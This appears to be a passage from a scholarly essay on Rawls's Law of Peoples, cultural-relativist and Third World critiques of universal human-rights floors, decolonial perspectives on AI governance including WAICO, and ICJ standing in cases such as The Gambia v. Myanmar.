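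To find the rules that should hold between peoples, Rawls adapts a thought experiment from his earlier book *A Theory of Justice* (1971). In the "original position", representatives choose principles from behind a "veil of ignorance", which hides the facts that would let them favour their own side. He first uses it inside a single liberal society, where the representatives act for citizens whose religion and philosophy they do not know. He then uses it with representatives of peoples, who do not know the size of their people's territory or population, or how strong or rich their people is.

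These second representatives have much less to choose from. Inside a society the parties compare rival theories of justice, including utilitarianism, but between peoples they only debate how to interpret eight principles that Rawls takes from the history of international law. He thinks they would reject utilitarianism at once, since no people would accept hardship on principle just because another people gained more. He then runs the second position again for decent peoples and argues that they would adopt the same eight principles:

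1. Peoples are free and independent, and other peoples must respect this.
2. They keep their treaties and other undertakings.
3. They are equal, and are parties to the agreements that bind them.
4. They do not intervene in each other's affairs.
5. They may fight in self-defence but may not start a war for any other reason.
6. They honour human rights.
7. They observe limits on how they fight.
8. They help peoples whose circumstances prevent them from having a just or decent government.

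The principles limit one another. Non-intervention has an exception for grave violations of human rights, and Rawls says that self-determination is "no shield" from condemnation. He attaches no such limit to the principle on treaties. In 1971, however, he had written that treaties bind states only if they are consistent with the other principles, and that an agreement to join in an unjustified attack is void from the start. The sixth principle arguably makes the 1971 condition unnecessary, because a people cannot honour human rights while carrying out a treaty to violate them.

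### What makes a people decent

A decent people must pass two tests. First, it must pursue its aims by peaceful means such as diplomacy and trade. Second, its legal system must secure human rights for everyone, impose duties that people can recognize as moral, and be run by officials who sincerely and not unreasonably believe that the law serves a common good.

A decent hierarchical society need not hold elections in which each person has one vote. Rawls imagines a "consultation hierarchy", in which everyone belongs to a group and the government must consult a body that represents each group. Officials must answer dissent on its merits, and unsatisfied dissenters may protest again.

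Rawls's example is an imaginary Muslim country called Kazanistan. Only Muslims may hold its highest political and judicial offices, but non-Muslims can worship without fear and rise to senior command in the army. He supposes that dissent there has improved the position of women, after judges agreed that the old rules did not fit the country's own idea of the common good.

Rawls thinks Kazanistan is less just than a liberal democracy, but he would tolerate it, mainly because contempt from liberal peoples would breed resentment, while a people that others respect is more likely to reform itself. Toleration requires liberal peoples to refrain from sanctions and also to accept decent peoples as equal members in good standing. Rawls even thinks it unreasonable for a liberal government to pay other peoples to become more liberal, though private citizens may raise money for the purpose. On that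 view, a liberal government should not offer Kazanistan cheap AI chips in return for free elections.

### The urgent rights and the Universal Declaration

Rawls gives his main list under four headings:

- life, which includes the means of subsistence and security;
- liberty, which means freedom from slavery, serfdom and forced occupation, and enough liberty of conscience "to ensure freedom of religion and thought";
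- personal property;
- formal equality, which means that similar cases receive similar treatment.

Later he gives examples of "urgent rights": freedom from slavery and serfdom, "liberty (but not equal liberty) of conscience", and the security of ethnic groups from mass murder and genocide. He presents neither list as complete.

Rawls makes the class of urgent human rights much larger in a footnote, where he says that Articles 3 to 18 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights may all count as human rights proper, "pending certain questions of interpretation". Those articles cover torture, fair trials, privacy, freedom of movement, asylum, nationality and marriage, among other things. He adds the rights in the conventions on genocide and apartheid because they follow from the others.

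Rawls still leaves out much of the Declaration. He classes Article 1, on equal dignity and rights, as a liberal aspiration. He also omits Article 2 (no discrimination in the enjoyment of rights), Article 19 (freedom of expression), Article 20 (assembly and association) and Article 21 (political participation and elections by equal vote). He sets aside the rights to social security and equal pay because they presuppose particular institutions. He also leaves out the right to education and most other social rights, apart from subsistence.

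The footnote is hard to reconcile with the rest of the book. Article 7 guarantees everyone the equal protection of the law, Article 16 gives women and men equal rights in marriage, and Article 18 protects the freedom to change one's religion. Kazanistan could satisfy all of these only if the "questions of interpretation" were settled strongly in its favour. Critics who quote only the four headings make Rawls's list look shorter than it is, but he never says how much of the Declaration's equality he means to keep.

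Rawls offers two grounds for the list. The rights are a subset of those that liberal citizens have, and they are also necessary for any system of social cooperation, since a society that regularly violates them is run by force. He avoids claiming that people are equal before God or have a special moral nature, because many decent peoples might reject such claims.

### The three roles

Rawls gives these rights three roles. A society must fulfil them for its institutions to count as decent. If it does, other peoples cannot justify forceful intervention, whether by sanctions or arms. The rights also "set a limit to the pluralism among peoples".

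Matthias Katzer (2022), in *Rawls's List of Human Rights and Self-Determination of Peoples*, points out that the second role does not imply that any violation justifies force, though readers often take it that way. Respect for the rights rules out intervention, but this leaves open what violations permit. Rawls reserves force for grave cases. He imagines a society like that of the Aztecs, which is harmless to its neighbours but enslaves its lower class and sacrifices some of them in its temples. Other peoples should first try to persuade it to stop. He thinks they may intervene only if the offences are egregious and sanctions fail.

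The third role matters most for agreements about values. Peoples should accept each other's differences over religion, family life and the best form of government, but no people can defend slavery as part of its culture. The rights bind outlaw states too, even if nobody there supports those rights.

### What peoples may agree to

Suppose Canada, India and Kazanistan are negotiating a treaty on AI tutors in state schools. Kazanistan wants each country to be free to have the tutors teach its established religion as true, as long as other faiths may run their own schools. This clause could be legitimate even though many Canadians would dislike it, because Rawls allows an established religion various privileges, and Kazanistan is an equal party whose consent counts even though its government is not elected. If the clause instead required the tutors to report children of a minority faith to the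 police, it would be illegitimate even if every country signed the treaty.

Consent is harder to assess when some signatories are neither liberal nor decent. Outlaw states and benevolent absolutisms have no representatives in the second original position, and Rawls thinks expansionist societies could endorse the Law of Peoples only as a *modus vivendi*, a truce that suits them for the time being. Any real AI agreement would probably need the signatures of some powerful governments that are neither liberal nor decent. A truce with them might be well worth having, but Rawls's argument from the equality of peoples would not give their consent the moral weight it gives Kazanistan's.

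### Is the list too thin?

Many human-rights theorists think Rawls tolerates too much. In *The Rawlsian Theory of International Law* (1995), Fernando Tesón credited an earlier version of the theory with moving beyond models that consider only states, but he found the role it gave human rights modest and thought it too forgiving of serious oppression. Allen Buchanan holds that a government's legitimacy depends on its protecting basic human rights, which he says include freedom of expression, freedom of association and protection from the worst forms of discrimination. Kok-Chor Tan, in his *Critical Notice of John Rawls The Law of Peoples*, stresses that decent peoples do not endorse the usual range of liberal rights, including free expression.

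Free expression is the most damaging omission, because people who cannot criticize their government in public will find it hard to protect the rights that Rawls does include. Rawls more or less concedes this. He says it may well be true that full democratic rights are necessary to prevent violations of human rights, and that if history shows hierarchical regimes nearly always to be oppressive, "the case for liberal democracy is made". He argues that a decent people is conceivable and would deserve toleration if it existed. This claim is much weaker than the one critics sometimes attribute to him, and much less useful to a diplomat deciding which real governments to trust.

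David Reidy defends Rawls's short list of human rights by distinguishing them from most treaty rights. As Katzer reports his view, Rawls's rights bind states regardless of consent, while most treaty rights bind only the states that accepted them, so one can support both Rawls's list and the much longer ones in international conventions. Katzer answers that treaties do not work only through consent, because governments also press others to join and comply, for example by considering human rights when they distribute aid. Reidy's position is stronger as a matter of law, since his distinction resembles the one between peremptory norms and ordinary treaty rights. But Katzer is right that this pressure conflicts with Rawls's view, since Rawls objects to paying peoples to become more liberal and so could hardly support aid that depends on free elections.

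Katzer thinks the value of self-determination best explains why Rawls kept his list of human rights short, since every additional right leaves a people less to decide for itself. This is a strong reason if other states may use force or sanctions to enforce every right on the list. If violating some rights would only draw criticism or a refusal to cooperate, adding those rights takes much less away from a people, and Katzer concludes that the reasons no longer clearly favour a short list.

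### Dissenters inside a tolerated people

In Kazanistan's consultation hierarchy, an atheist born into a Muslim family would be consulted through a group, which may be the one she wants to leave. Liberal peoples who agree to respect Kazanistan are respecting an arrangement that she rejects. For this kind of reason, Tan and Charles Beitz, an American political theorist, have both argued that a global original position should represent individuals.

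Rawls replies that such a procedure would give everyone the rights of liberal citizens, and so would assume that only liberal societies are acceptable. Leif Wenar adds, in Katzer's summary, that Rawls builds his principles from ideas in a shared public culture, and that global public culture contains many ideas about relations between peoples but few about relations between persons. This explains Rawls's method well but offers little comfort to the atheist, because governments did much to shape global public culture.

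Rawls also compares peoples to churches, which a liberal state may consult as equals even though the Catholic Church is a hierarchy and the Congregational church is not. The comparison fails because a country is harder to leave than a church. A Catholic can leave the church and keep her home, her job and her vote, whereas someone who rejects her country's order has to emigrate. Rawls sees the problem and requires decent societies to allow emigration and help with it. But he also gives peoples a qualified right to limit immigration, so she may be allowed to leave and have nowhere to go. He replies, correctly, that the right to marry also depends on finding someone willing, but failing to marry does not leave a person under a government that ranks her below her neighbours.

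Buchanan made a related objection in a 2000 article, arguing that Rawls treats each people as politically united and so has little to offer on conflicts within states, including those over secession. Rawls does deny that a people may secede to keep slaves, as the American South tried to do, but this covers only the easiest case.

*Overlapping Consensus View of Human Rights* defends Rawls by arguing, with Islam as the test case, that even religious societies can accept his short list of human rights on their own terms. It attributes most liberal discontent to decent peoples' view of persons as members of groups first, which seems right. Rawls can accept this view in a society whose members share it, but he needs stronger protection than consultation for those who do not.

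Uwe Steinhoff goes much further and claims that Rawls's premises, if thought through, would permit slavery and even genocide. Rawls can answer that the peoples in his second original position already respect human rights. But he counts a people as decent only if it accepts the urgent rights, so the agreement of decent peoples cannot be independent evidence that his list of those rights is correct. It shows only that a people can accept the list without becoming liberal.

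### Beitz's alternative

In *The Idea of Human Rights* (2009), Beitz bases his account on what governments, courts, UN bodies and campaigners are doing when they invoke human rights. He contrasts this with two older approaches, looking for rights people have by nature and looking for values on which all cultures agree.

In Beitz's account of human rights practice, each state has the first responsibility for protecting its people's urgent interests against predictable dangers, and a state's failure gives outsiders a reason to act. They may occasionally use force, but far more often they publish reports, offer help, attach conditions to trade or support local activists. A proposed right has to pass three tests. The interest it protects must be important enough to be a political priority, states must be able to protect that interest usefully through law or policy, and a state's failure to do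 so must be a proper concern for outsiders.

Beitz's account has an advantage over Rawls's here because it separates whether something is a human right from whether violating it might justify war. Free expression can then be a human right even though a government's closing a newspaper would not justify an invasion.

Because governments shaped the practice, it may contain their mistakes and omissions. Beitz can reply that his three tests allow criticism of particular rights, as when he uses them to doubt that there is a human right to democratic government. But the tests depend on judgments about what is important and what is properly of international concern, which governments will dispute. The Rawlsian answer puts a few clauses out of bounds, which makes it more useful for deciding which treaties should be void. Beitz's answer gives negotiators reasons of varying strength to object to many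 more clauses, so it is better for deciding which treaties deserve support.

### Rawls's list and the Commission's list

To decide whether a norm is peremptory, the International Law Commission asks whether states accept it as such, including some states that Rawls would call outlaws. Rawls asks what liberal and decent peoples could endorse under fair conditions, so a vote among actual governments could not change his list of rights. The Commission's list of peremptory norms and Rawls's list of urgent human rights still overlap a good deal.

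| International Law Commission | Rawls |
|---|---|
| Aggression | Forbidden by the fifth principle, not listed as a human right |
| Genocide | Included among the urgent rights |
| Crimes against humanity | Not named, but most would violate the rights to life and liberty |
| Basic rules of humanitarian law | Covered by the seventh principle, with an exception for supreme emergencies |
| Racial discrimination and apartheid | Apartheid included; lesser racial discrimination unclear |
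| Slavery | Included, along with serfdom and forced occupation |
| Torture | Included through Article 5 of the Universal Declaration |
| Self-determination | A right of peoples under the first principle, limited by human rights |

Two of the differences between Rawls's list and the Commission's are serious. Rawls's formal equality requires officials to treat similar cases alike, which does not by itself stop a legislature from declaring that race makes cases different. His remarks on apartheid and Article 7 suggest that he would condemn such a law, but the Commission's list prohibits it outright. Rawls also allows an exception to his limits on war in a "supreme emergency", which he thought might have covered British bombing of German cities while Britain fought alone. The Commission recognizes no such exception for deliberate attacks on civilians.

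In other respects Rawls asks for more. As Katzer notes, liberty of conscience and personal property go beyond the recognized peremptory norms, and so does subsistence. This can matter a great deal, as with the treaty requiring AI tutors to report children of a minority faith, which Rawls would condemn at once. Under the Commission's list, someone would first have to show that the reporting was part of a persecution severe and systematic enough to be a crime against humanity, or that it breached another listed norm, such as the ban on racial discrimination.

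## Third World and cultural-relativist criticism of universal floors

Rawls and the International Law Commission list different universal limits, but both assume that some exist. Two groups of critics doubt this, or at least doubt the lists. Cultural relativists argue that supposedly universal rights express the values of one part of the world. Scholars of Third World Approaches to International Law (TWAIL) argue that powerful states have used universal standards to dominate weaker ones, especially the former colonies that these scholars call the Third World. Either criticism could be true without the other. For example, a powerful state could use a ban on torture as a pretext for invasion even if every culture accepted the ban, and a right to property might express only European values without harming anyone.

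### The anthropologists' statement of 1947

In 1947, while a UN commission was preparing the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, UNESCO sent intellectuals around the world a questionnaire about human rights. The American anthropologist Melville Herskovits answered with a "Statement on Human Rights", which *American Anthropologist* published that December. He argued that universal rights encoded Euro-American notions of the individual and private property, and would end up serving imperialist aims. Readers came to treat the statement as the official position of American anthropology, although he wrote it in a personal capacity, according to the American Anthropological Association's *2020 Statement on Anthropology and Human Rights* (2020).

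Relativists argue that people learn right and wrong from the society that raises them, and that nobody can judge all societies from outside them all. In their view, those who claim to do so are usually applying their own society's standards without noticing. This was a reasonable worry in 1947, when European powers still ruled most of Africa and the peoples they ruled had no vote on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

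Defenders of universal rights later cited the UNESCO questionnaire as proof that all cultures share the principles behind the declaration. The anthropologist Mark Goodale searched the archives for *Letters to the Contrary* and found this claim implausible. UNESCO's 1949 book printed 30 replies. Goodale found 22 more, along with letters from people who refused to take part, including a co-founder of the American Civil Liberties Union who thought the era of general resolutions about liberty was over. His research refutes this argument for universality, but it doesn't help relativists much, because some fifty replies from intellectuals can't show what whole cultures reject either.

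The anthropologists eventually changed their minds. In 1999 the members of the American Anthropological Association adopted a declaration that took the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as its "base line", and they accepted a duty to protest when any society denies people the full realization of their humanity. In 2020 the association added that earlier attempts to write down human rights had been "culture-bound", and that no jurisdiction should impose its own interpretation on another.

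The more basic problem with Herskovits's position is that it undermines the protection he wanted for colonized peoples and minorities. If no standard applies across cultures, nobody can tell an empire that approves of conquest that it is wrong to destroy them. He could fairly object to the declaration's choice of rights, including private property, but denying that any protection holds everywhere would contradict his own demand for one.

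### Bangkok and "Asian values"

Asian governments met in Bangkok from 29 March to 2 April 1993 to prepare for a UN world conference on human rights in Vienna. The Independent counted 49 Asia-Pacific countries at the meeting, including China, Iraq, Syria and Burma. The *Bangkok Declaration* (1993), published by the Japanese information centre HURIGHTS OSAKA, is more cautious than its reputation as a relativist manifesto suggests.

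The governments called human rights "universal in nature" and declared that no violation of them could be justified. They added that one must bear in mind "national and regional particularities and various historical, cultural and religious backgrounds", but they named no right that these particularities would alter. Many of their complaints were about how outsiders use human rights, including applying double standards, making development aid conditional on human rights, and using rights "as an instrument of political pressure".

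Some officials went further and argued that Asian societies value order, family and community above the individual. In an exchange that Goodale recounts, Bilahari Kausikan, a Singaporean ambassador, argued that the extent of people's rights is a product of their history. This argument is most persuasive on timing, since Western countries industrialized before most of their people could vote, and it can seem unfair to demand that poor countries do everything at once. Thailand's prime minister, Chuan Leekpai, told the Bangkok meeting that changes "must emerge primarily from within".

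The Indian economist Amartya Sen gave the best-known reply in *Human Rights and Asian Values* (1997). He doubts that the people of Asia, who make up well over half of humanity, share values that set them apart from everyone else. He points out that the Indian emperor Ashoka called for tolerance between religious sects in the third century BCE, and that the Mughal emperor Akbar defended religious freedom in the 1590s, while the Inquisition was still active in Europe. He also argues that Plato and Augustine were hardly less authoritarian than Confucius. Sen concludes that no tradition is uniform enough for a government to cite it as settled against human rights, though he does not claim that ancient Asians believed in them.

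A government may not speak for everyone in its culture. If it closes a newspaper in the name of Asian values, the editor who objects is just as Asian. Asian non-governmental organizations contradicted their own governments at Bangkok, insisting that international solidarity with their struggle "cannot be considered to be an encroachment" on sovereignty, as the Australian activist paper Green Left reported in *Human rights*. The *Asian Human Rights Charter* (1998), published by HURIGHTS OSAKA, dismissed theories of Asian values as "a thin disguise" for authoritarianism. Activists have no mandate to speak for a whole culture either, but their dissent refutes a government's claim that everyone in the culture agrees.

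When governments adopted the United Nations' *Vienna Declaration and Programme of Action* at the world conference in June 1993, they kept the phrase about particularities but also accepted that every state must protect all human rights, whatever its political, economic or cultural system. The declaration is soft law, so it settles little by itself, but it shows that the Bangkok governments did not insist on a cultural exemption.

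### Rights that people can recognize as their own

The Sudanese legal scholar Abdullahi An-Na'im accepts part of the relativist case. In *Human Rights in Cross-Cultural Perspectives* (1992), he argues that people will not keep standards they regard as foreign, so support for rights has to grow through argument inside each culture and then through dialogue between cultures. His hardest example is the Qur'anic punishment of amputation for theft. Many Muslims cannot regard this punishment as cruel because they believe God prescribed it, and condemnation from outside will not change that. But Muslim jurists can argue that the state must first secure social justice, and that the conditions for imposing the punishment are almost impossible to meet. An-Na'im expects such arguments to restrict the use of amputation without abolishing it in principle.

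An-Na'im agrees with the Thai prime minister that change should come from within, but his method needs people who are free to argue for it. His teacher, the religious reformer Mahmoud Mohamed Taha, proposed a new reading of Islamic law, and the Sudanese government hanged him for apostasy in 1985. Internal debate therefore cannot fully replace a floor, because participants need some protection before they can begin. The method is also slow, so it does little for people who face imminent amputation.

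Jack Donnelly, an American political scientist, offers a different compromise in *The Relative Universality of Human Rights* (2007). He concedes that most cultures, including Western ones, had no practice of human rights for most of their history. He calls the rights universal in a functional sense, because modern states and markets threaten people everywhere and human rights are the best protection anyone has found. In his view, the concept of a right should be the same everywhere, but more detailed conceptions of it and the ways of putting it into practice may vary.

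The functional argument works well against appeals to tradition, because a government that runs a modern police force cannot dismiss torture in police cells as a Western problem. Donnelly's distinction between the concept of a right and conceptions of it is less clear. It would not settle, for instance, whether Rawls's imaginary Kazanistan respects freedom of religion when it reserves its highest offices for Muslims, because that dispute is about how much the concept itself includes.

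### Savages, victims and saviours

The legal scholar Makau Mutua shifts attention from the content of human rights to the people who promote them. *Savages, Victims, and Saviors* (Mutua 2001) argues that the human-rights movement casts everyone in one of those three roles. The savage appears to be a non-Western state but is really the culture behind it. The victim is a powerless innocent, usually not white. The saviour is the UN, a Western government or a Western charity, bringing liberal values to people who supposedly lack them. Mutua thinks this continues the colonial mission to civilize.

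Mutua has good historical evidence for his criticism. The murder of Jews in Europe moved Western states to create a human-rights movement, but the enslavement of Africans and the colonization of Africa, Asia and Latin America had not. Some of the powers that tried the Nazi leaders at Nuremberg were brutalizing their own colonies. Mutua also quotes Rosalyn Higgins, a British judge who sat on the committee that oversees the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, as observing that liberal democracies often treat the Covenant as a splendid document for other countries. And he objects that the movement counts people tortured by a state as victims, but not people who starve in a famine.

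He thinks this attitude is self-defeating. Slobodan Milošević, the Yugoslav president, could exploit Serbs' resentment of Western arrogance to distract them from his indictment for war crimes. American University's *Rethinking Human Rights Politics* (2025) gives a more recent example, in which American leaders highlighted the plight of Afghan women to justify their own policies.

Mutua wants Africans, Asians, Muslims, Hindus and others to help rewrite human rights, with more weight on groups, duties and economic rights. He says explicitly that he does not reject human rights wholesale, and he condemns "cynical cultural manipulators" who defend repression in the name of culture. He also cites the Kenyan legal scholar Yash Ghai's criticism of Asian governments that did so.

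Mutua's treatment of local activists is less convincing. At a 1989 retreat on Crete, many non-Western organizations asked the big international groups to do more. He suggests that such activists are elites who depend on Western money and would be repudiating themselves if they objected. Some may be, but one can discount almost any local voice this way, and governments accused of abuses do it all the time. He also wants to start from "the moral equivalency of all cultures", which fits badly with his own condemnation of colonial atrocities. On female genital mutilation, he proposes studying the practice and the disagreements about it before finding ways of "modifying or discarding" it without shaming anyone. That is sensible, but it already assumes a standard by which the practice may need to change.

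### Sovereignty and empire

Antony Anghie's historical argument in *Imperialism, Sovereignty and the Making of International Law* grew out of his work as a research assistant to Nauru's commission of inquiry. Australia had mined phosphates on the Pacific island while administering it, first under the League of Nations and then under the UN. Anghie concluded from this work that international law had legitimized colonial exploitation and had also developed ways of blocking claims for reparations.

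Anghie uses the term "dynamic of difference" for a recurring pattern in which jurists declare one culture universal and civilized and another particular and uncivilized, and then devise legal doctrines to close the gap. The sixteenth-century Spanish theologian Francisco de Vitoria used natural law to justify Spain's intervention in the Americas. Nineteenth-century lawyers such as John Westlake rejected natural law and based international law on the consent of sovereign states, but they did not count the consent of non-European societies. An essay in the journal of HKW, a Berlin cultural centre, describes how Japan made major changes to its society and government to meet Europe's "standard of civilization".

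This history raises a difficulty for both main theories of peremptory norms, since moral reasoning and state consent each served empire in turn. It also undermines any claim that a rule is safe because it came from the right kind of source. Anghie thinks the pattern persists in international financial institutions, and in *The Evolution of International Law* he extends the argument to the war on terror.

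The origin of a legal doctrine does not determine how people can use it later, though. Nauru, for example, sued Australia at the ICJ in 1989. The court agreed in 1992 to hear most of the claim, and Australia settled the following year for A$107 million. The money did not restore the island, but a former colony had used international law against the state that once governed it.

Anghie also argues that post-colonial states repeated the civilizing mission against their own minorities. If so, sovereignty alone cannot protect people from domination. Minorities whose own government is trying to assimilate them by force need rules that no government can set aside, and so do people whom a foreign power is trying to "civilize".

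### Where the critics rely on peremptory norms

The governments that stressed national particularities in the Bangkok Declaration also condemned racial discrimination, apartheid, colonialism, foreign aggression and ethnic cleansing in the same document. They called the denial of self-determination to peoples under colonial or foreign rule "a grave violation of human rights". None of them suggested that South Africa's history might excuse apartheid. This is good evidence that they thought some prohibitions apply whatever the local culture approves, but not of how they ranked those norms in law, since they did not use the word "peremptory".

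Mutua similarly traces the real roots of universal rights to the campaigns against slavery and colonial rule. His criticism depends on those campaigns having been right everywhere, including in countries where slavery was traditional.

The history of these norms also counts against the idea that they are simply Western exports. Third World states helped push Article 53 through in Vienna. In 1973 the General Assembly adopted its convention against apartheid by 91 votes to 4, with 26 abstentions. The four votes against came from South Africa, Portugal, the United Kingdom and the United States. The convention was plainly not a Western project, although some opponents had legal objections to it and did not defend apartheid itself.

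### What the criticisms damage

Of these arguments, only the claim that no standard can apply across cultures threatens the existence of a human-rights floor. Neither Herskovits nor the Bangkok governments could hold to that claim consistently, and Mutua and Anghie do not rely on it in their arguments. The other arguments are better as criticisms of which rights belong in the floor or who enforces it.

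Criticisms of which norms were selected apply differently to the two lists. Rawls's list includes personal property and subsistence, while the Commission's includes neither. Herskovits's objection to private property therefore applies to Rawls's list, and Mutua's complaint about famine applies to the Commission's. Mutua also objects that human rights prescribe Western political democracy. That may be a fair criticism of the human rights movement as a whole, but neither list requires elections.

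There is a good deal of truth in complaints about enforcement, but they do not show that the underlying rule is wrong. If the police arrest only poor thieves, the remedy is fairer policing, not repealing the law against theft. The rule on void treaties is also harder to abuse than sanctions or an invasion, because finding a treaty void does not involve sending troops. Persistent abuse strengthens the case for a short list of rights, but only where other states may enforce those rights by sanctions or force.

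### Decolonial writing on AI

Shakir Mohamed, Marie-Therese Png and William Isaac brought the Third World criticism to AI in *Decolonial AI* (2020). They used the idea of coloniality, the survival of colonial patterns of power after colonial rule ends. Their examples included low-paid data labelling, the testing of systems in countries with weak legal protection, and the dominance of a few rich countries in writing AI ethics guidelines. They wanted developers to learn from the people their systems affect. Their criticism was mainly about who builds AI and writes its rules, and a human-rights floor could be part of the remedy.

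In *Lost in Translation*, Oguine, Oguine and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 experts in 10 countries, including Nigeria, Kenya, Bangladesh, Mexico and Jamaica, and asked them to define five common AI values in their own cultural context. Participants described privacy as something that families and communities share, and fairness as access to the technology and a say in its design. One called applying an outsider's ethics to an unfamiliar culture "a colonial practice".

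The study is too small to show what any country thinks, and asking people to define a value "based on your cultural context" encourages them to emphasize differences. It also has the problem of who speaks for a culture. One of the quotations about Māori families carries the number of a participant listed as Bangladeshi, which looks like a labelling error.

Still, the experts' complaints were mostly demands for more protection, not for exemptions from it. They objected to companies taking data without consent, to traumatic and unprotected work for content moderators, and to systems that do not work in Swahili. Collective privacy is a harder case. Requiring a community's agreement before a company may use its health records gives each member a second safeguard, while letting a family's consent replace a daughter's removes her only one. An AI-values agreement could allow the first rule and forbid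 the second without treating either culture as backward.

*Insidious by Design* (2026), a paper on language models and South African universities, applies Herskovits's objection to language models. It argues that models trained on Western data encode the individual as the basic unit of analysis and rights as properties of individuals. It draws on Sabelo Mhlambi's work on ubuntu, a southern African ethic in which a person becomes a person through other people. The models plausibly have this slant, but ubuntu need not weaken protection for individuals. When South Africa's Constitutional Court abolished the death penalty in *S v Makwanyane* (1995), several judges relied on ubuntu, using a local tradition to go beyond what international law required, much as An-Na'im would hope.

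Governments in the global South also show little sign of collectively rejecting rights-based rules for AI. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) notes that in their Santiago Declaration, Latin American and Caribbean states expressly aligned themselves with UNESCO's AI principles, which follow a human-rights approach.

China offers a different model in the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Its founding members, including Russia, Pakistan and Indonesia, signed its agreement on 16 July 2026 (Gokce, *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai*, 2026). The Chinese state news agency Xinhua reports President Xi Jinping's claim that WAICO answers "the call of the Global South" (*Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*, 2026).

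Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, compared the proposed organization with 14 other AI governance bodies and instruments before the signing. The team, based in Beijing and Rio de Janeiro, found that WAICO was unusual among multilateral bodies in combining membership open to any sovereign state, no test of shared values, and a focus on development. They scored each text's emphasis on five themes, mostly from 0 to 1, and combined the scores as follows:

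orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

WAICO scored +2, UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics +1 and the Council of Europe's AI convention −1.5. The formula assumes that rights and development are opposed, which is one of the points in dispute. It is also skewed toward positive scores, since a text that gave full weight to all five themes would score +1 rather than 0. The scores are therefore better evidence of what each text emphasizes than of any conflict between the global South and human rights.

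WAICO's open membership suits states that remember the "standard of civilization", because no state has to prove it is the right kind of country before joining. But Sen's question about who speaks for a culture applies to China's claim to speak for the global South as much as to any other such claim. A rule about who may join is also different from a limit on what members may agree. Gokce reports that the founding agreement commits WAICO to the purposes of the UN Charter, which include promoting human rights. A state could join without accepting a particular model of democracy, but it could not use WAICO to release itself from the bans on apartheid or torture.

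## Who can invoke a peremptory norm, and before which court

A rule that every government accepts may still have no court to apply it. The nineteenth-century English jurist John Austin thought that a rule without a sovereign to enforce it was not law, and some lawyers have a milder version of this doubt about peremptory norms. The usual reply is that a rule can bind those whom nobody can punish, as a constitution binds a supreme court whose judgments are final. A government's legal advisers may also refuse to approve an unlawful treaty that no judge would see.

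How far the doubt is justified depends largely on the case law. A state can bring a case before an international court only if it has standing (the right to make the complaint) and the court has jurisdiction (power over the accused state). A victim who sues a foreign government in a national court also has to overcome that government's immunity. Since 1970, international judges have relaxed the rules on standing considerably but have left those on jurisdiction and immunity almost unchanged.

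### Which states may complain

In 1966 the ICJ dismissed a challenge by Ethiopia and Liberia to apartheid in South West Africa, now Namibia. It held that neither had a legal interest of its own in how South Africa treated the territory's people. The judges split seven to seven, and the president's casting vote decided the case.

The Court took a different view four years later in *Barcelona Traction*. Belgium sued Spain over the bankruptcy of an electricity company, on behalf of Belgian shareholders. It lost because the company was Canadian, so only Canada could claim for it. In passing, the Court distinguished duties that a state owes to another state, such as fair treatment of the other state's investors, from duties it owes to the international community as a whole. It said that all states have a legal interest in the second kind, which includes the bans on aggression and genocide and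 protection from slavery and racial discrimination.

The remark did not affect the result, and an interest in a rule does not obviously give a state the right to sue over it. Later in the same judgment, the Court said that universal human-rights treaties did not entitle states to protect victims who were not their own nationals.

*Belgium v. Senegal* (2012) established that the legal interest gives a state the right to sue, at least under a treaty. Belgium wanted Senegal to prosecute or extradite Hissène Habré, a former president of Chad who had lived in Senegal since 1990 and whom many former prisoners accused of torture. The UN Convention against Torture requires its parties to do one or the other. The Court held that all parties to the convention share an interest in compliance, so any of them may demand that another stop a breach. Belgium did not have to show that any victim was Belgian.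 Such duties are called *erga omnes partes*, meaning that a state owes them to all the parties to a treaty rather than to all states.

The Gambia went further in November 2019, when it sued Myanmar under the Genocide Convention over the killing and expulsion of the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. The Gambia had no direct connection with the events. Myanmar argued that the real applicant was the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation, a group of 57 states that had backed the case and, according to Myanmar, was paying for all of it. The International Court of Justice (2022) ruled that The Gambia had sued in its own name, and that neither its backers nor its motives affected jurisdiction. The court voted fifteen to one to let the case proceed.

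Judge Xue Hanqin dissented, arguing that a common interest in a treaty does not give every party a right to sue. The majority's view is better, because genocide is often a crime by a state against its own people, and if only an injured state could complain, there might be nobody to do so. The ruling on funding also helps small states, which can bring an expensive case if others share the cost.

On 19 November 2026, the International Court of Justice gave its final judgment on responsibility in *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026). It found by nine votes to six that Myanmar had committed genocide, the Court's first such finding against a state. According to Akin's *ICJ Renders Historic Judgment In The Myanmar Genocide Case* (2026), the dissenters thought the majority had not excluded other reasonable explanations of Myanmar's conduct. They disagreed with the majority about proof of intent, and a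 claim against a state under any peremptory norm may face similar problems of evidence.

The Court also let The Gambia claim reparation for the victims. In 2001 the International Law Commission proposed that uninjured states should be able to do this, but it admitted that the proposal partly went beyond existing law. *Reparation for the Rohingya* (Jane Alice Hofbauer and Philipp Janig, EJIL: Talk!, 2026) describes earlier practice as "scarce to non-existent" and the order as the Court's first of its kind. The order requires Myanmar to let the Rohingya return safely and to compensate them where it cannot restore what they lost. The Court refused to order citizenship for all of them, which may make a safe return much harder.

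Myanmar has two years to report on the steps it has taken, and the Court will settle the amount of compensation later. It is very uncertain whether Myanmar will comply. Human Rights Watch's *World Court Finds Myanmar Committed Rohingya Genocide* (2026) notes that the Security Council has never used its power to enforce an ICJ judgment. It also reports that a rebel force, the Arakan Army, now controls most of Rakhine State, so Myanmar's government could not bring the Rohingya home alone even if it wanted to.

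Belgium and The Gambia each sued under a treaty that their opponent had also joined. Under the International Law Commission's conclusion 17, a state may complain of a breach of a peremptory norm even without such a treaty. But a court can hear the complaint only if it has jurisdiction over the other state.

### Why a peremptory norm does not give the Court jurisdiction

The ICJ can hear a case between states only if both have accepted its jurisdiction. They may do so in a general declaration, for a single dispute, or by joining a treaty under which disputes can be taken to the Court, as Article IX of the Genocide Convention allows. The Gambia could sue Myanmar because both had joined that convention without rejecting Article IX.

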